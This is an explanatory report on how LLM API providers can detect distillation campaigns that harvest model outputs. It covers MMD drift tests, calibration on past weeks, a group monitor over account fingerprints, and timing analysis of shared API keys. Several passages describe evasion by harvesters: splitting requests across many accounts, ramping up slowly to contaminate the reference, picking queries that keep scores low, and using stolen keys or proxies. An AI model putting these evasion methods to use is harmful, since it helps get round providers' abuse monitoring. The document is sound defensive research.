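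The first term is the average similarity between two different requests in the window, and the second is the same average for the reference. The third, which is subtracted, is twice the average similarity between a request in the window and one in the reference. If the window and the reference come from the same mix of requests, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0, though chance can make it slightly negative.

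Suppose B's mathematics problems have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another and 0.2 to ordinary requests, and ordinary requests have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another. B's MMD² is then 0.8 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.7. C's sales questions might well produce a similar value, since they are also like one another and unlike ordinary requests.

If harvesting makes up only part of the window, the signal shrinks with the square of its share. With 10% mathematics problems and 90% ordinary requests, the value in this example falls from 0.7 to 0.007, and with 5% mathematics problems it falls to 0.00175.

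To set the threshold, the researchers drew two random batches of 1,500 requests from the benign reference, calculated the MMD² between them, and repeated this 1,000 times. They used the 95th percentile of these values as the threshold. They then compared each new window of 1,500 requests with 20 benign batches and flagged the window if the average MMD² exceeded the threshold.

At 10,000 requests a week, B would fill such a window in about a day. The average account in Xiaomi's campaign, at 13 requests a day, would need nearly four months.

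### Results on fourteen pairs

The harvesting queries in the 14 pairs included medical questions, reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, and text derived from Wikipedia. Most of the normal queries came from single-task research datasets, and only the medical pair used real chat traffic.

The researchers adapted older detectors to the same embeddings and windows, and let PRADA and SEAT flag unusually low as well as unusually high scores. The average results were:

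| Harvesting in the window | MMD | PRADA | SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% | 31.7% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% | 64.5% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% | 93.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 66.3% | 97.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% | 100% |

MMD was clearly the best overall. A detector based on each request's distance from the average ordinary request caught more of the windows with 5% harvesting than MMD did (70.5%), but it also flagged 14.2% of ordinary windows.

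The 59.0% average covers a wide range of results. At 5% harvesting, MMD caught every window when the attacker sent templated reading questions, but only 4% of windows when the attacker sent Wikipedia text to either of two question-answering models. For the medical pair, it caught 46.7% of windows at 5% harvesting and 100% at 10%.

Because 5% of single benign comparisons exceed the threshold, one might expect a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The rate was 5.3% when the researchers compared each window with one benign batch. It fell to 0.3% when they averaged comparisons with either 5 or 20 batches, because an average varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

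In one test, the attacker chose queries to keep the MMD low. When harvesting made up 5% of the window, detection fell from 84% to 70% or 78%, depending on the method, but it stayed at 100% once harvesting reached 10%. The accuracy of the attacker's copy also fell, from 76% to 67%. Liu and colleagues tried this on only one pair and warn that a stronger attacker might do better.

### Encoders, window size and contaminated references

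The choice of encoder had little effect on the false-alarm rate, which ranged from 0.3% to 1.7% across five encoders. The detection rate at 5% harvesting varied more, from 52.0% to 72.1%.

MMD detected harvesting far more often in larger windows. On five of the pairs, it caught 1.2% of windows with 5% harvesting when each window had 100 requests, and 74.4% when each had 1,500. At 10% harvesting, the figures were 4.8% and 93.6%. Chance variation in the MMD² shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of requests, so small shifts are easier to detect in larger windows. With 1,500 requests per window, lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at 5% harvesting from 74.4% to 83.6%, and false alarms from 0% to 1.6%.

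The provider's sample of ordinary traffic may itself contain harvesting that nobody has noticed. To measure the effect, the researchers added harvesting queries to the reference:

| Harvesting in the reference | Ordinary windows flagged | Windows with 5% harvesting flagged | Windows with 10% harvesting flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
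| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

These results follow from the formula. If a share *ρ* of the window and a share *c* of the reference are harvesting, the MMD² is proportional to (*ρ* − *c*)², so it depends only on the size of the gap between the two shares. The test flags about 60% of windows when the gap is five percentage points, whether the extra harvesting is in the window or in the reference, and almost none when the gap is zero.

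The test still always caught an account that did nothing but harvest, because the gap remained at least 90 points. The greater danger is to innocent customers, because at 5% contamination the test flagged most ordinary windows.

### The same kind of test on weekly chat traffic

Khilar ran an MMD test on WildChat, with each window holding a real week's requests from a few hundred users. The threshold should have flagged 1% of weeks without a campaign, but it flagged 11.6%. That rate is uncertain because there were only 24 test weeks, but it is far above Liu and colleagues' 0.3%.

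The score was still informative. It caught campaigns that used *MetaMath*'s problems in 60% of weeks. In a separate comparison, Khilar reset the threshold afterwards so that exactly 1% of the ordinary test windows exceeded it, and the test still caught 58%. A deployed system can't set its threshold this way, because it needs one before the traffic arrives.

Much of the gap probably comes from how Liu and colleagues drew their ordinary windows. They split each normal dataset at random, using 80% of it as the reference and drawing test windows from the other 20%. The two parts had no order in time, so they could differ only by chance. Real traffic also changes over time, for example when a school term starts, a new model comes out, or a large customer changes its product. Thresholds that Khilar set once, on early weeks, flagged 12% of later ordinary weeks instead of 1%.

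Random drawing also breaks up each user's requests. Suppose 5% of traffic is about chemistry. In 1,500 requests drawn independently, the chemistry share typically differs from 5% by 0.6 percentage points. If the window instead contains 100 users who each send 15 requests on a single subject, the typical difference is 2.2 points. A week with 8% chemistry would be extraordinary if the requests were independent, but fairly ordinary if they came from 100 such users. A threshold based on shuffled requests will therefore flag the traffic of a few busy chemistry students as an attack.

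Khilar confirmed this in a simulation with groups of users who shared interests. Thresholds based on randomly recombined accounts produced false-alarm rates of 31% for one detector and 100% for another. Thresholds based on whole past windows gave 0.6%.

With these random draws, Liu and colleagues never tested an innocent customer whose requests differed from the reference as a whole, a gap that matters even more when scoring a single account. A's shop questions would be far from a provider's general traffic, as would requests from most products that do one job. The 0.3% is therefore weak evidence of how often the test would flag real business accounts.

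### Calibrating on whole past weeks

The provider should therefore calibrate on whole past weeks, not on shuffled requests. It scores each past week against the weeks before it, just as it will score the next one, and sets the threshold from those scores. To test single accounts, it would use one real account's whole week as the unit, score thousands of production accounts this way over several weeks, and set the threshold where 1% of them exceed it. Because many honest accounts are narrow, that threshold could be high enough that B stays below it.

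Whole weeks are necessary but not sufficient. Khilar's MMD test already used them, with a reference that moved forward each week, and still produced the 11.6%. Another experiment, with a target of 5%, shows how the problem grows with the size of the window:

| How Khilar set the threshold | False alarms, 100 accounts | False alarms, 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on early weeks | 18.8% | 56.2% |
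| On recent whole weeks, with a fixed reference | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| On recent whole weeks, with a moving reference | 3.4% | 28.7% |

Larger windows helped Liu and colleagues because their ordinary traffic did not drift. In real traffic, a larger window reduces chance variation but not drift, so drift accounts for more of the score.

One remedy is to use a score that drift affects less, such as Khilar's two-scale score, which produced 0.7% false alarms under the same conditions as the MMD test. A longer history can also help. When Khilar used all earlier weeks to set thresholds for three detectors of coordinated groups, the detectors flagged 1.8% to 1.9% of ordinary windows in a final test on new weeks, which did not include MMD. Khilar therefore advises providers to expect about twice the intended rate.

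A provider with one score per week needs 99 past weeks of scores before a new one can rank in the top 1%, and by then the oldest scores are nearly two years old. Scoring many accounts or smaller groups within each week produces more scores, but those from the same week share that week's drift, so they provide less information than the same number of scores from separate weeks.

A harvester can also exploit a moving reference by starting slowly. In one of Khilar's tests, a campaign that grew steadily through the eight calibration weeks was caught 12% of the time once it reached full volume, compared with 95% for one that started suddenly. Freezing the reference on early weeks raised detection to 44%, but gave a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. More history doesn't solve this, because a 1% threshold depends on the highest 1% of past scores, and a few contaminated weeks can supply all of those scores.

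Correcting false alarms can also contaminate the reference. Pal and colleagues suggest that when staff clear a flagged user, the provider could add that user's queries to its examples of ordinary traffic and retrain the detector. This would stop it from flagging C after every test run. But if staff cleared B by mistake, the detector would learn to treat B's mathematics problems as normal.

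## Work spread over many accounts

If the operator of account B split its 10,000 weekly mathematics problems among 300 accounts, each would send about 33 a week, which is as many as a keen student might ask. At that rate, one account would take 45 weeks to fill the 1,500-request window that Liu and colleagues used. Each account would still be narrow in subject, but a threshold high enough to avoid flagging the student would also miss the campaign's accounts.

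The provider has a better chance if it adds the accounts' requests together, because 300 such students in the same week would be very unusual.

### Why pooling restores the signal

Suppose mathematics makes up 4% of ordinary traffic and 8% of a campaign's requests, and the campaign has 50 accounts that send 33 requests each. The score *z* introduced earlier, which compares a subject's share of requests with its share of ordinary traffic, depends on which accounts the provider pools:

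| Accounts pooled | Requests | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| One campaign account | 33 | 1.2 |
| All 50 campaign accounts | 1,650 | 8.3 |
| The 50 and 200 ordinary accounts | 8,250 | 3.7 |
| The 50 and 9,950 ordinary accounts | 330,000 | 0.6 |

Roughly one ordinary account in eight would score 1.2 or more by chance. Pooling the 50 accounts multiplies the score by √50, or about seven. Adding ordinary accounts to the pool lowers the score, and in a pool of 10,000 accounts the campaign is no longer detectable.

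The provider therefore has to find the right accounts to pool. It can't try every combination, since there are about 10⁵³ ways to choose 50 accounts from 250. It needs either records that connect the accounts or a calculation that finds the group from the requests.

The best detection method also depends on how the campaign divides its work. In experiments on an image classifier, Khilar found that scoring each account separately was enough when a few accounts each sent many queries. Pooling the whole population worked best when campaign accounts were numerous. Searching for a group of accounts worked best when many accounts each sent few queries, as long as they numbered no more than about 2.3 times the square root of the population, or 73 accounts in a population of 1,000.

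### Links from payment, device and network records

The most direct way to find the group is to look for accounts that share a payment card, device or network address. A shared detail is stronger evidence of a common owner when few accounts have it. Three accounts that share a card probably have one owner, but 3,000 accounts behind a university's network address probably belong to many people.

Anthropic connected the accounts in the campaigns it reported in February partly through shared payment methods and matching network addresses. But such links can be missing or misleading. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), proxy services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. Accounts opened with different stolen cards share no payment record, and a stolen key's billing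 details lead to the victim.

The provider may not hold the records. Anthropic found that networks of fraudulent accounts spread their traffic across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms, and a cloud platform may handle billing itself. CyberScoop reported that the federal advisory also describes requests sent through third-party aggregators, which obscure data about the user.

Even a correct link between accounts may connect only intermediaries, not their customers. In one case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic investigated an account used to draft a grant application for research on pox viruses. It traced the account's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. But the account was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so the shared proxies were little help in identifying who had written the application.

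### A monitor that uses only the requests

Khilar built a monitor for cases where these records don't connect the accounts. Once a week, it searches for a group of accounts whose requests are unusual when taken together. The provider doesn't have to know in advance how many accounts belong to the campaign or what they ask about.

The monitor starts by giving each account a topic fingerprint. It converts every request into an embedding and picks 300 random directions in the embedding space. For each direction, it turns the request's position into an angle and represents the request as an arrow of length 1 at that angle. It then adds up the account's arrows:

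*ρ*ⱼ = Σ exp(−i *ω*ⱼ · *x*ₖ),

where *x*ₖ is the embedding of the account's *k*th request, *ω*ⱼ is the *j*th direction, and the exponential is the standard notation for an arrow at a given angle.

If each request is an arrow of length 1, three requests at 10°, 15° and 20° add up to an arrow almost 3 long, while three at 0°, 120° and 240° cancel out. An account that keeps sending requests on one subject therefore produces long arrows. The monitor needs many directions because requests on different subjects can have the same angle in one direction by chance.

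The monitor then subtracts from the fingerprint what the same number of ordinary requests would produce, based on up to 100,000 requests from the four preceding weeks, and corrects for volume as described earlier. It also rescales the fingerprint so that ordinary traffic varies equally in every direction. Otherwise, the variation in popular subjects could hide everything else.

The monitor then subtracts the average fingerprint of all accounts that week. If exam season shifts everyone's requests in the same direction, this removes the shift.

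Next, it measures how alike the accounts are. If *y*ᵢ is the corrected fingerprint of account *i*, the likeness of two different accounts is

*R*ᵢⱼ = (*y*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ) / (|*y*ᵢ| |*y*ⱼ|).

The numerator multiplies the two fingerprints number by number and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. *R*ᵢⱼ is 1 if both accounts depart from ordinary traffic in the same direction, however far each departs. It is 0 if their departures are unrelated, and negative if they are opposed.

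The monitor sets every account's likeness to itself to 0, a step Khilar calls hollowing. To see why this matters, suppose accounts 1 and 2 belong to a campaign, and account 3 belongs to a student who asks only about chemistry. Their made-up fingerprints are (3, 4), (4, 3) and (−12, 9).

| Accounts compared | Plain product | Likeness after hollowing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 24 | 0.96 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
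| 2 and 3 | −21 | −0.28 |
| 1 with itself | 25 | 0 |
| 2 with itself | 25 | 0 |
| 3 with itself | 225 | 0 |

The student's 225 is by far the largest of the plain products, so a search for the strongest pattern would find one student's focus on chemistry. After hollowing, the strongest pattern is the similarity between accounts 1 and 2.

To select a group, the monitor gives each account a number *v*ᵢ. It chooses the numbers that maximise the sum of *R*ᵢⱼ*v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ over all pairs, with the squares of the numbers adding up to 1. These numbers form the top eigenvector of the matrix of likenesses. Accounts that resemble one another get large numbers with the same sign. In the example, the numbers are 0.68, 0.71 and −0.20. The monitor then takes the fewest accounts that make up half of the total weight.

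Finally, it computes the group's two-scale score, described earlier, which tends to be high when accounts share a subject that ordinary traffic rarely covers. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds the 99th percentile of the scores from whole past weeks. Processing a week with a few hundred accounts took about 0.2 seconds on one graphics processor.

### Tests on public chat logs

Khilar tested the monitor by adding artificial campaigns to WildChat, treating each network address as an account. Khilar made all the design choices using data up to April 2024, including 24 weeks for testing, then fixed the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The later weeks were a necessary check because repeatedly adjusting a detector to the same data makes its results look better than they should.

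In each test, 50 campaign accounts replaced ordinary ones. Together they sent about 1,640 requests a week, and each sent as many as a typical ordinary account. A detection counted only if the alarm went off with the campaign present and did not go off without it.

The first version of the monitor had no hollowing. The table compares that version with four other tests on the 24 development weeks. One test pooled all the accounts, and the other three were aimed at unusual accounts. Of those three, one scored each account separately, one checked whether too many accounts were moderately unusual, and one looked for accounts concentrated in the same topics.

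| Source of the campaign's prompts | Monitor without hollowing | All accounts pooled | Best of the three account tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MetaMath*'s mathematics problems | 93% | 71% | At most 1% |
| *Magicoder*'s programming problems | 62% | 46% | 0% |
| Alpaca's varied tasks | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts on one narrow subject | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts at random | 1% | 0% | 0% |
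| False alarms | 0.7% | 4.1% | 2.9% to 7.5% |

The account tests detected almost nothing, even though they raised false alarms more often than the intended 1%. Pooling all the accounts detected many of the mathematics campaigns, because the campaign made up a large part of the population here. The monitor did best, but only for campaigns on a narrow, unusual subject.

For the final test on the untouched weeks, the dataset campaigns used only *MetaMath*'s problems:

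| Method | False alarms | Campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor without hollowing | 1.8% | 86% |
| Monitor with hollowing | 1.9% | 100% |
| Hollowing, with up to 20 groups scored each week | 1.9% | 97% |
| Search for topic cells with unusual volume | 1.5% | 61% |

The monitor's detection rates were similar with a second, related embedding model, and in larger weekly populations of 260 to 469 accounts. The simple count of requests in each topic cell also detected a good share of the campaigns, but its false-alarm rate rose to 11.3% in the larger populations.

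These percentages are less precise than they look, because results from the same week are not independent. Even if a detector caught the campaign in all 17 weeks, its true rate of missed weeks could be as high as 16%, at the 95% confidence level. The 86% to 100% figures also may not carry over to other subjects, because every dataset campaign in the final test used mathematics problems. Programming problems, for example, were harder to detect in the development weeks.

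An alarm identifies only some of the campaign's accounts. Without hollowing, 94% to 100% of the flagged accounts belonged to the campaign, but the monitor flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's 50 accounts, or about 6 to 15. With hollowing, it flagged about half of them in the final test. The selection rule should produce roughly that result if all 50 accounts carry similar weight, since it stops once it has half the total weight.

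### Small campaigns in large populations

The campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of the population in these tests. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 campaign accounts would be 0.05%. To test rarer campaigns, Khilar built larger populations by combining accounts from different weeks, and kept the campaign at 50 accounts and 1,640 requests. The results below are for the monitor without hollowing. Khilar set its thresholds afterwards to give exactly 1% false alarms, which a working system couldn't do.

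| Accounts in the population | Campaign's share | Campaigns caught | Caught if the monitor knew the right accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

In the last column, the campaign's own accounts still scored above the threshold at every size. The monitor selected other accounts instead and so missed the campaign. Hollowing alone didn't solve this, because a larger population contains more groups of ordinary users with shared interests, and the members of some groups resembled one another more than the campaign accounts did.

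Scoring up to 20 groups instead of one raised detection to 93% to 100%, still with thresholds set afterwards. With thresholds set in advance, the best version produced 5% false alarms in populations of about 5,000 to 7,500 accounts and caught 53% to 100% of the campaigns. Detection was probably also easier in these populations than in real ones, because users from different weeks are less likely to be discussing the same news or homework.

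Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms near 1% and caught a useful share of campaigns when campaign accounts made up 2.5% or less of the population. Even the 3,500 accounts Alibaba used at its peak would exceed 2.5% only at a provider with fewer than 140,000 active accounts. But Alibaba's accounts sent far more requests than those in Khilar's tests, so the tests don't show whether the monitor would miss a campaign of that size.

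Partial linkage makes the search much easier. Khilar started from a known 30% of a campaign, or 15 of the 50 accounts, as payment records might provide, and added the 50 accounts most like them in the hollowed matrix. The result included 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts, in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. However, it contained 65 accounts in total, so at least 15 were innocent. Khilar also assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, and again set the thresholds afterwards.

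All of these results come from consumer chat, and ordinary accounts on an API may resemble one another more than WildChat's users do.

### Keys that take turns

A provider can use timing to connect accounts without reading their requests. A campaign needs a program, which Khilar calls the dispatcher, to choose a key for each request. The dispatcher might go through the keys in order, pick one at random, or use whichever is least busy. Each method affects when requests arrive and when their answers end, and the provider can log both times.

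If eight workers share forty keys, and each waits for an answer before sending its next request on a randomly chosen key, there are never more than eight requests in flight. When one key falls idle, its worker soon starts a request on another. Forty independent users would not produce this pattern, because one person's pause does not prompt someone else to start.

Khilar measures this with the occupancy ratio:

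occupancy ratio = Var(*N*) / Σ Var(*X*ᵢ),

where *X*ᵢ is the number of requests in flight on key *i*, *N* is the total for all the keys, and Var is the variance over time.

Suppose each of the eight workers has a request in flight 80% of the time. The total in flight then averages 6.4, with a variance of 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. Each of the forty keys averages 0.16 requests in flight, with a variance of about 0.157, so their variances add up to 6.27. The occupancy ratio is 1.28 / 6.27, or about 0.2.

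If forty independent users were each busy to the same degree, the variance of their total would equal the sum of their variances, so the ratio of the two would be 1. Their total would typically differ from its average by 2.5 requests, compared with 1.1 for the eight workers.

A ratio above 1 means keys tend to be busy at the same time. An overloaded server can cause this by slowing everyone's answers at once. In Khilar's tests, this slowdown only raised the ratio, so it did not make independent users look as if they were taking turns.

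Khilar tested the ratio with simulated clients and a small model. In a run with 742 keys, random groups of 40 simulated human users had ratios of about 1.00, give or take 0.05. Forty keys that eight workers used at random had a ratio of 0.075, lower than in the example because the workers were busy more of the time. But a simulated legitimate company that spread one queue of work over ten keys had a ratio of 0.087, so the measure did not distinguish it from a campaign.

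Some dispatchers leave other traces. If the workers take keys in order from a shared list, the busy keys form a cluster on the list, which moves along as answers finish and new requests start. At the end of the list the cluster returns to the beginning, so Khilar calls the list a ring. The provider can recover the order of the list by checking which keys' requests overlap most. If each worker instead goes through the list separately, an answer on a given key is usually followed by a request on the same other key, the next one on the list.

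Khilar's classifier combines these signs to identify the type of dispatcher. Khilar reports that it correctly identified the type for all 12 groups in the 742-key run, including groups from five types that were not used to set its thresholds.

### From a few known accounts to the rest

Timing is most useful when the provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts, perhaps from a payment record or from the content of their requests. It can then compare every other key with this seed in three ways:

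- whether the key tends to be busy when the seed is idle;
- whether it tends to start a request within a second of an answer ending on a seed key, or the reverse;
- whether it tends to be busy at the same moments as the seed.

The method chooses between the comparisons by leaving out each seed key in turn and checking which comparison ranks it highest. It then uses that comparison to rank all the remaining keys.

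In the 742-key run, Khilar started from 20% of each group, or eight keys out of forty. For four groups, the ranking had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.98 after ten minutes and 0.92 to 1.00 after 20 minutes. These groups were the keys chosen at random, the keys chosen by a fixed rule for each task, the pairs of keys that received the same request, and the legitimate company.

Other common dispatchers, including shared lists, were harder, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.81. Shared lists were harder because keys far apart on a list rarely overlap.

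A high AUC can leave many innocent keys near the top of the ranking. In an earlier run with 703 keys, the random group had an AUC of 0.97, so about 20 innocent keys ranked above each campaign key on average. When Khilar took as many keys from the top as the group contained, 72% of them belonged to it. The seed also has to be reliable, since AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.15 when half of the seed keys didn't belong to the group.

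### A test on production traffic

Khilar repeated the test on three one-hour samples from Chutes, the platform whose log records times but no text. The samples had between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts, and Khilar treated each account as a key. The log does not label campaigns, so Khilar added 11 simulated groups with answer times drawn from the same hour. Khilar adjusted the code on the first hour and then ran it unchanged on the other two.

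Much of the method carried over. The same four kinds of group had AUCs of 0.94 to 1.00 after 20 minutes, again from a 20% seed. The classifier correctly identified 10 of the 11 simulated groups in every hour and flagged at most 4% of random groups of real accounts. But among 3,000 accounts, an AUC of 0.95 means that about 150 innocent accounts rank above each campaign account on average. The ranking can help an investigator decide which accounts to examine, but it would be a poor basis for automatic bans.

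Blind search, which has no seed, did much worse. It failed to find the simulated ring among all the accounts in any of the three hours. Khilar's formula had predicted that it would succeed within 20 to 24 minutes in samples of only 500 real accounts. In those samples, the search needed the full first hour of traffic to find one of two rings, and it found neither ring in the other two hours.

The problem is that unrelated accounts also overlap by chance, and more accounts produce more chance patterns. According to the formula, the observation time needed is proportional to

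number of accounts / (strength of the ring)²,

where the strength measures how far the ring's pattern of overlaps stands out. Twice as many accounts take twice as long, while a ring twice as strong takes a quarter of the time. The first hour's results suggested that real traffic needs about 2.8 times as long as the simulations had implied.

The search found a group that Khilar hadn't added. In the first hour, 46 real accounts completed between 183 and 191 requests each, almost all to one model. If a program had assigned those requests to the accounts at random, the counts would typically have differed from their average by about 14. Counts this close together are strong evidence that a program was working through a list of accounts.

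In another hour, Khilar found a similar group of 56 accounts, but only by searching the busier accounts separately after the planned test had failed. Finding the 46-account group among about 3,000 accounts took an hour. If the formula holds, finding that group among 100,000 accounts would take about 33 hours.

Nobody outside the groups knows who ran them or why. The timing shows that their accounts shared machinery, but not what they were used for. Their behaviour matches a setting in a public program for sharing API keys, and Khilar notes that using accounts this way on Chutes may be entirely legitimate.

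For that reason, Khilar recommends starting from accounts already suspected of harvesting. The content monitor could supply them. Even without hollowing, it flagged 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts with few mistakes, and the timing method used a seed of about that size.

No public log allows a direct test of this combination, because WildChat doesn't record when requests arrived and Chutes has no text. Khilar also tested the two methods at very different volumes. In the content tests, each campaign account sent about 33 requests a week. In the 742-key run, eight workers shared forty keys, and each of those keys sent roughly 200 requests an hour. Alibaba's accounts sent about 36 an hour on the busiest day, between those two rates.

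## False alarms, missed campaigns and what follows a flag

Even an accurate detector can flag more innocent customers than harvesters, because harvesters are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 500 of them are harvesting. A detector that catches 90% of harvesters flags 450 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,500 innocent accounts, so only about 31% of the flags are correct.

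| False-alarm rate | Harvesters flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 450 | About 100 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 450 | About 1,000 | 31% |
| 1% | 450 | About 10,000 | 4% |

The general formula is

odds that a flagged account is harvesting = (harvesters / innocent accounts) × (detection rate / false-alarm rate).

In the middle row, this gives odds of 1/1,999 × 900, or 0.45 to 1. Catching all 500 harvesters would raise the share of correct flags only from 31% to 33%, so the provider gains far more by reducing false alarms.

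The same arithmetic applies to account B, the mathematics job. With overlapping evidence counted once, B's behaviour was 28 times as common among harvesters as among production accounts. If one account in 2,000 is a harvester, the probability that an account like B is harvesting is only about 1.4%.

However, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help article on its API, says the company sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse in new accounts. If one new account in 50 were harvesting and the false-alarm rate were still 0.1%, 95% of the flags on new accounts would be correct. This assumes that honest new customers look no more suspicious than other customers, which may be wrong for companies that have just changed providers.

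False alarms also accumulate when a detector runs every week. A detector with a 0.1% weekly false-alarm rate would flag about 5% of innocent accounts within a year if it flagged different accounts each week. If it always flagged the same accounts, the total would stay near 1,000, but those customers would be under permanent suspicion. When Khilar tested the group monitor on later weeks of chat traffic, a quarter of the runs without a campaign raised at least one false alarm within 16 weeks, although the intended rate was 1% a week.

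### Honest customers who look like harvesters

False alarms fall mostly on customers whose ordinary work resembles harvesting. The table lists five kinds, with evidence that could help clear each one.

| Customer | Why it looks like harvesting | Evidence that could help clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or regression suite | Fixed template, narrow subject, even coverage | The same questions return at each run, and a live product uses the same system prompt |
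| Permitted training-data generation | It is the same activity | A record of the provider's approval |
| Bulk labelling | One template applied to thousands of different texts | A product that displays or uses the labels |
| Academic study | Benchmark questions, often with several answers to each | A named institution and a study plan |
| Reseller | High volume at all hours, from many programs | A resale contract and separate identifiers for its users |

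The first kind set off Khilar's two-scale monitor about as often as simulated harvesting did. As mentioned earlier, innocent groups that ran the GSM8K problems triggered it in 79% to 80% of the development weeks, whether they used three or ten accounts. The later weeks gave similar results:

| Detector | Harvesting caught | Innocent test from ten accounts flagged | Innocent test from three accounts flagged |
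|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor without hollowing | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Monitor with hollowing | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Hollowing, with up to 20 groups scored | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Search for topic cells with unusual volume | 61% | 46% | 46% |

Hollowing probably helped the three-account group because it makes the monitor rely on similarity between accounts, and three accounts form only three pairs. A company that spread its tests over ten accounts got no such benefit. The detectors' overall false-alarm rates of 1.5% to 1.9% do not reflect this problem, because they come from ordinary weeks of chat to which Khilar had added no test groups.

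The November 2026 Hacker News post, in which an anonymous firm blamed its automated tests for Anthropic's accusation, may describe such a false alarm. Cornelißen reports that the post drew more than 450 points and nearly 100 direct replies, but that the poster added nothing further. The case remains unconfirmed. Another anonymous user in the thread claimed that Anthropic's systems had flagged an agent for "reasoning extraction" while it was working on tax forms.

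Several commenters suspected that a thief had used the firm's key. If so, Anthropic could have classified the traffic correctly but wrongly held the customer responsible. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic found that most stolen keys came from legitimate customers who had accidentally exposed them, for instance in public code or app packages. In a case from Anthropic's September report, intruders used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Someone collecting training data could use a stolen key in the same way.

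Cornelißen advises companies to use separate keys for production, tests and benchmarks, and to log which program sent each request and why. The company behind account C, the regression test, could also use the change history of its test code to show that the test existed long before the accusation. That would give the provider a specific explanation to check, though it would not prove that nobody had trained a model on the stored answers. A company that had kept no such records could hardly produce them in 24 hours.

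### The level a campaign must exceed

Honest customers who behave alike also make campaigns harder to catch. Khilar calls this similarity "benign coordination", whether it comes from shared homework or shared scripts. Because of it, a monitor that searches for unusually similar accounts will find some group every week, whether or not anyone is harvesting training data.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the score that each week's most distinctive innocent group exceeded in only 1% of past weeks. If the threshold is 3.3, the monitor will miss a campaign that scores 3.2, even though in most weeks no innocent group scores that high.

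The threshold therefore depends on the provider's honest customers, and must be higher if many of them run benchmarks from several accounts. In a simple model, innocent groups score independently and an average week contains *ν* of them. To be flagged, a campaign must score higher than all but a fraction *α*/*ν* of innocent groups, where *α* is the false-alarm rate. If *α* is 1%, the campaign must score higher than 99% of innocent groups when there is one a week, and 99.95% when there are 20.

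The chat data did not fit this model. For the two-scale score, the threshold stayed about the same as the population grew. So a provider can't work out its threshold from how many customers it has, and has to measure how coordinated they are.

Khilar suggests comparing the strongest pattern of similarity among real accounts with the strongest pattern after shuffling the data. A ratio of 1 would mean real accounts are no more coordinated than expected by chance. Within one public chat log, the ratio nearly doubled, from 1.14 in the development weeks to 2.22 in the later ones. Nobody has published the same measurement for a commercial API.

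### When campaign and customers behave alike

Some campaigns may behave exactly like innocent groups. Suppose such a group appears in a share *π* of weeks and produces any given set of requests with the same probability as the campaign does. Suppose also that the rest of the week's traffic is unrelated to both.

A detector that catches the campaign in a share *β* of weeks must then flag the innocent group just as often when it appears. Those false alarms make up *πβ* of all weeks. If the provider allows false alarms in at most a share *α* of weeks, then *πβ* can't exceed *α*, so

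*β* ≤ *α* / *π*.

With *α* at 1%, the provider can catch the campaign in at most 50% of weeks if such a group appears in 2% of weeks, and in at most 10% of weeks if one appears in 10%. If one appears every week, the limit is 1%, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

The same reasoning applies to single accounts. Suppose 1% of innocent accounts behave exactly like B, perhaps because they generate training data with permission. A provider that accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can then catch at most 10% of harvesters like B, not the 90% in the opening example, however many features it combines. To catch more, it would need evidence that differs between the two groups, such as a list of approved customers.

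### Slightly different campaigns take longer to catch

If a campaign differs even slightly from innocent traffic, the provider can accumulate evidence over several weeks. Khilar measures the difference as *D*, which is how much one week of the campaign raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio on average. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed scores if there is a campaign, divided by their probability if there isn't.

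The provider raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/*α*. For an *α* of 1%, that is 100. Without a campaign, the ratio averages 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The logarithm has to climb from 0 to ln 100, or 4.6, so the average detection time is about

ln(1/*α*) / *D* weeks.

If *D* is 0.5 a week, this is 4.6/0.5, or about nine weeks. It is about two weeks if *D* is 2 and nearly two years if *D* is 0.05. At the 1,640 requests a week in Khilar's tests, a campaign would send about 15,000 requests in nine weeks.

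The formula assumes that weekly scores are independent, that the campaign continues unchanged, and that the provider knows how scores are distributed with and without it. Real traffic drifts, and a provider rarely knows what the next campaign will look like, so detection will usually take longer than the formula predicts.

Khilar also measured how much a harvester gains before an alarm is raised. For campaigns that used *MetaMath*'s problems, the ordinary weekly test typically raised its first alarm in week 1. By then, the campaign had sent enough requests to improve a small student model's GSM8K score by 8.8 percentage points. A cumulative test that limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1% took until week 3, when the gain was 12.7 points. The cumulative test avoids many false alarms about innocent customers, but the harvester keeps the data it collected before the alarm.

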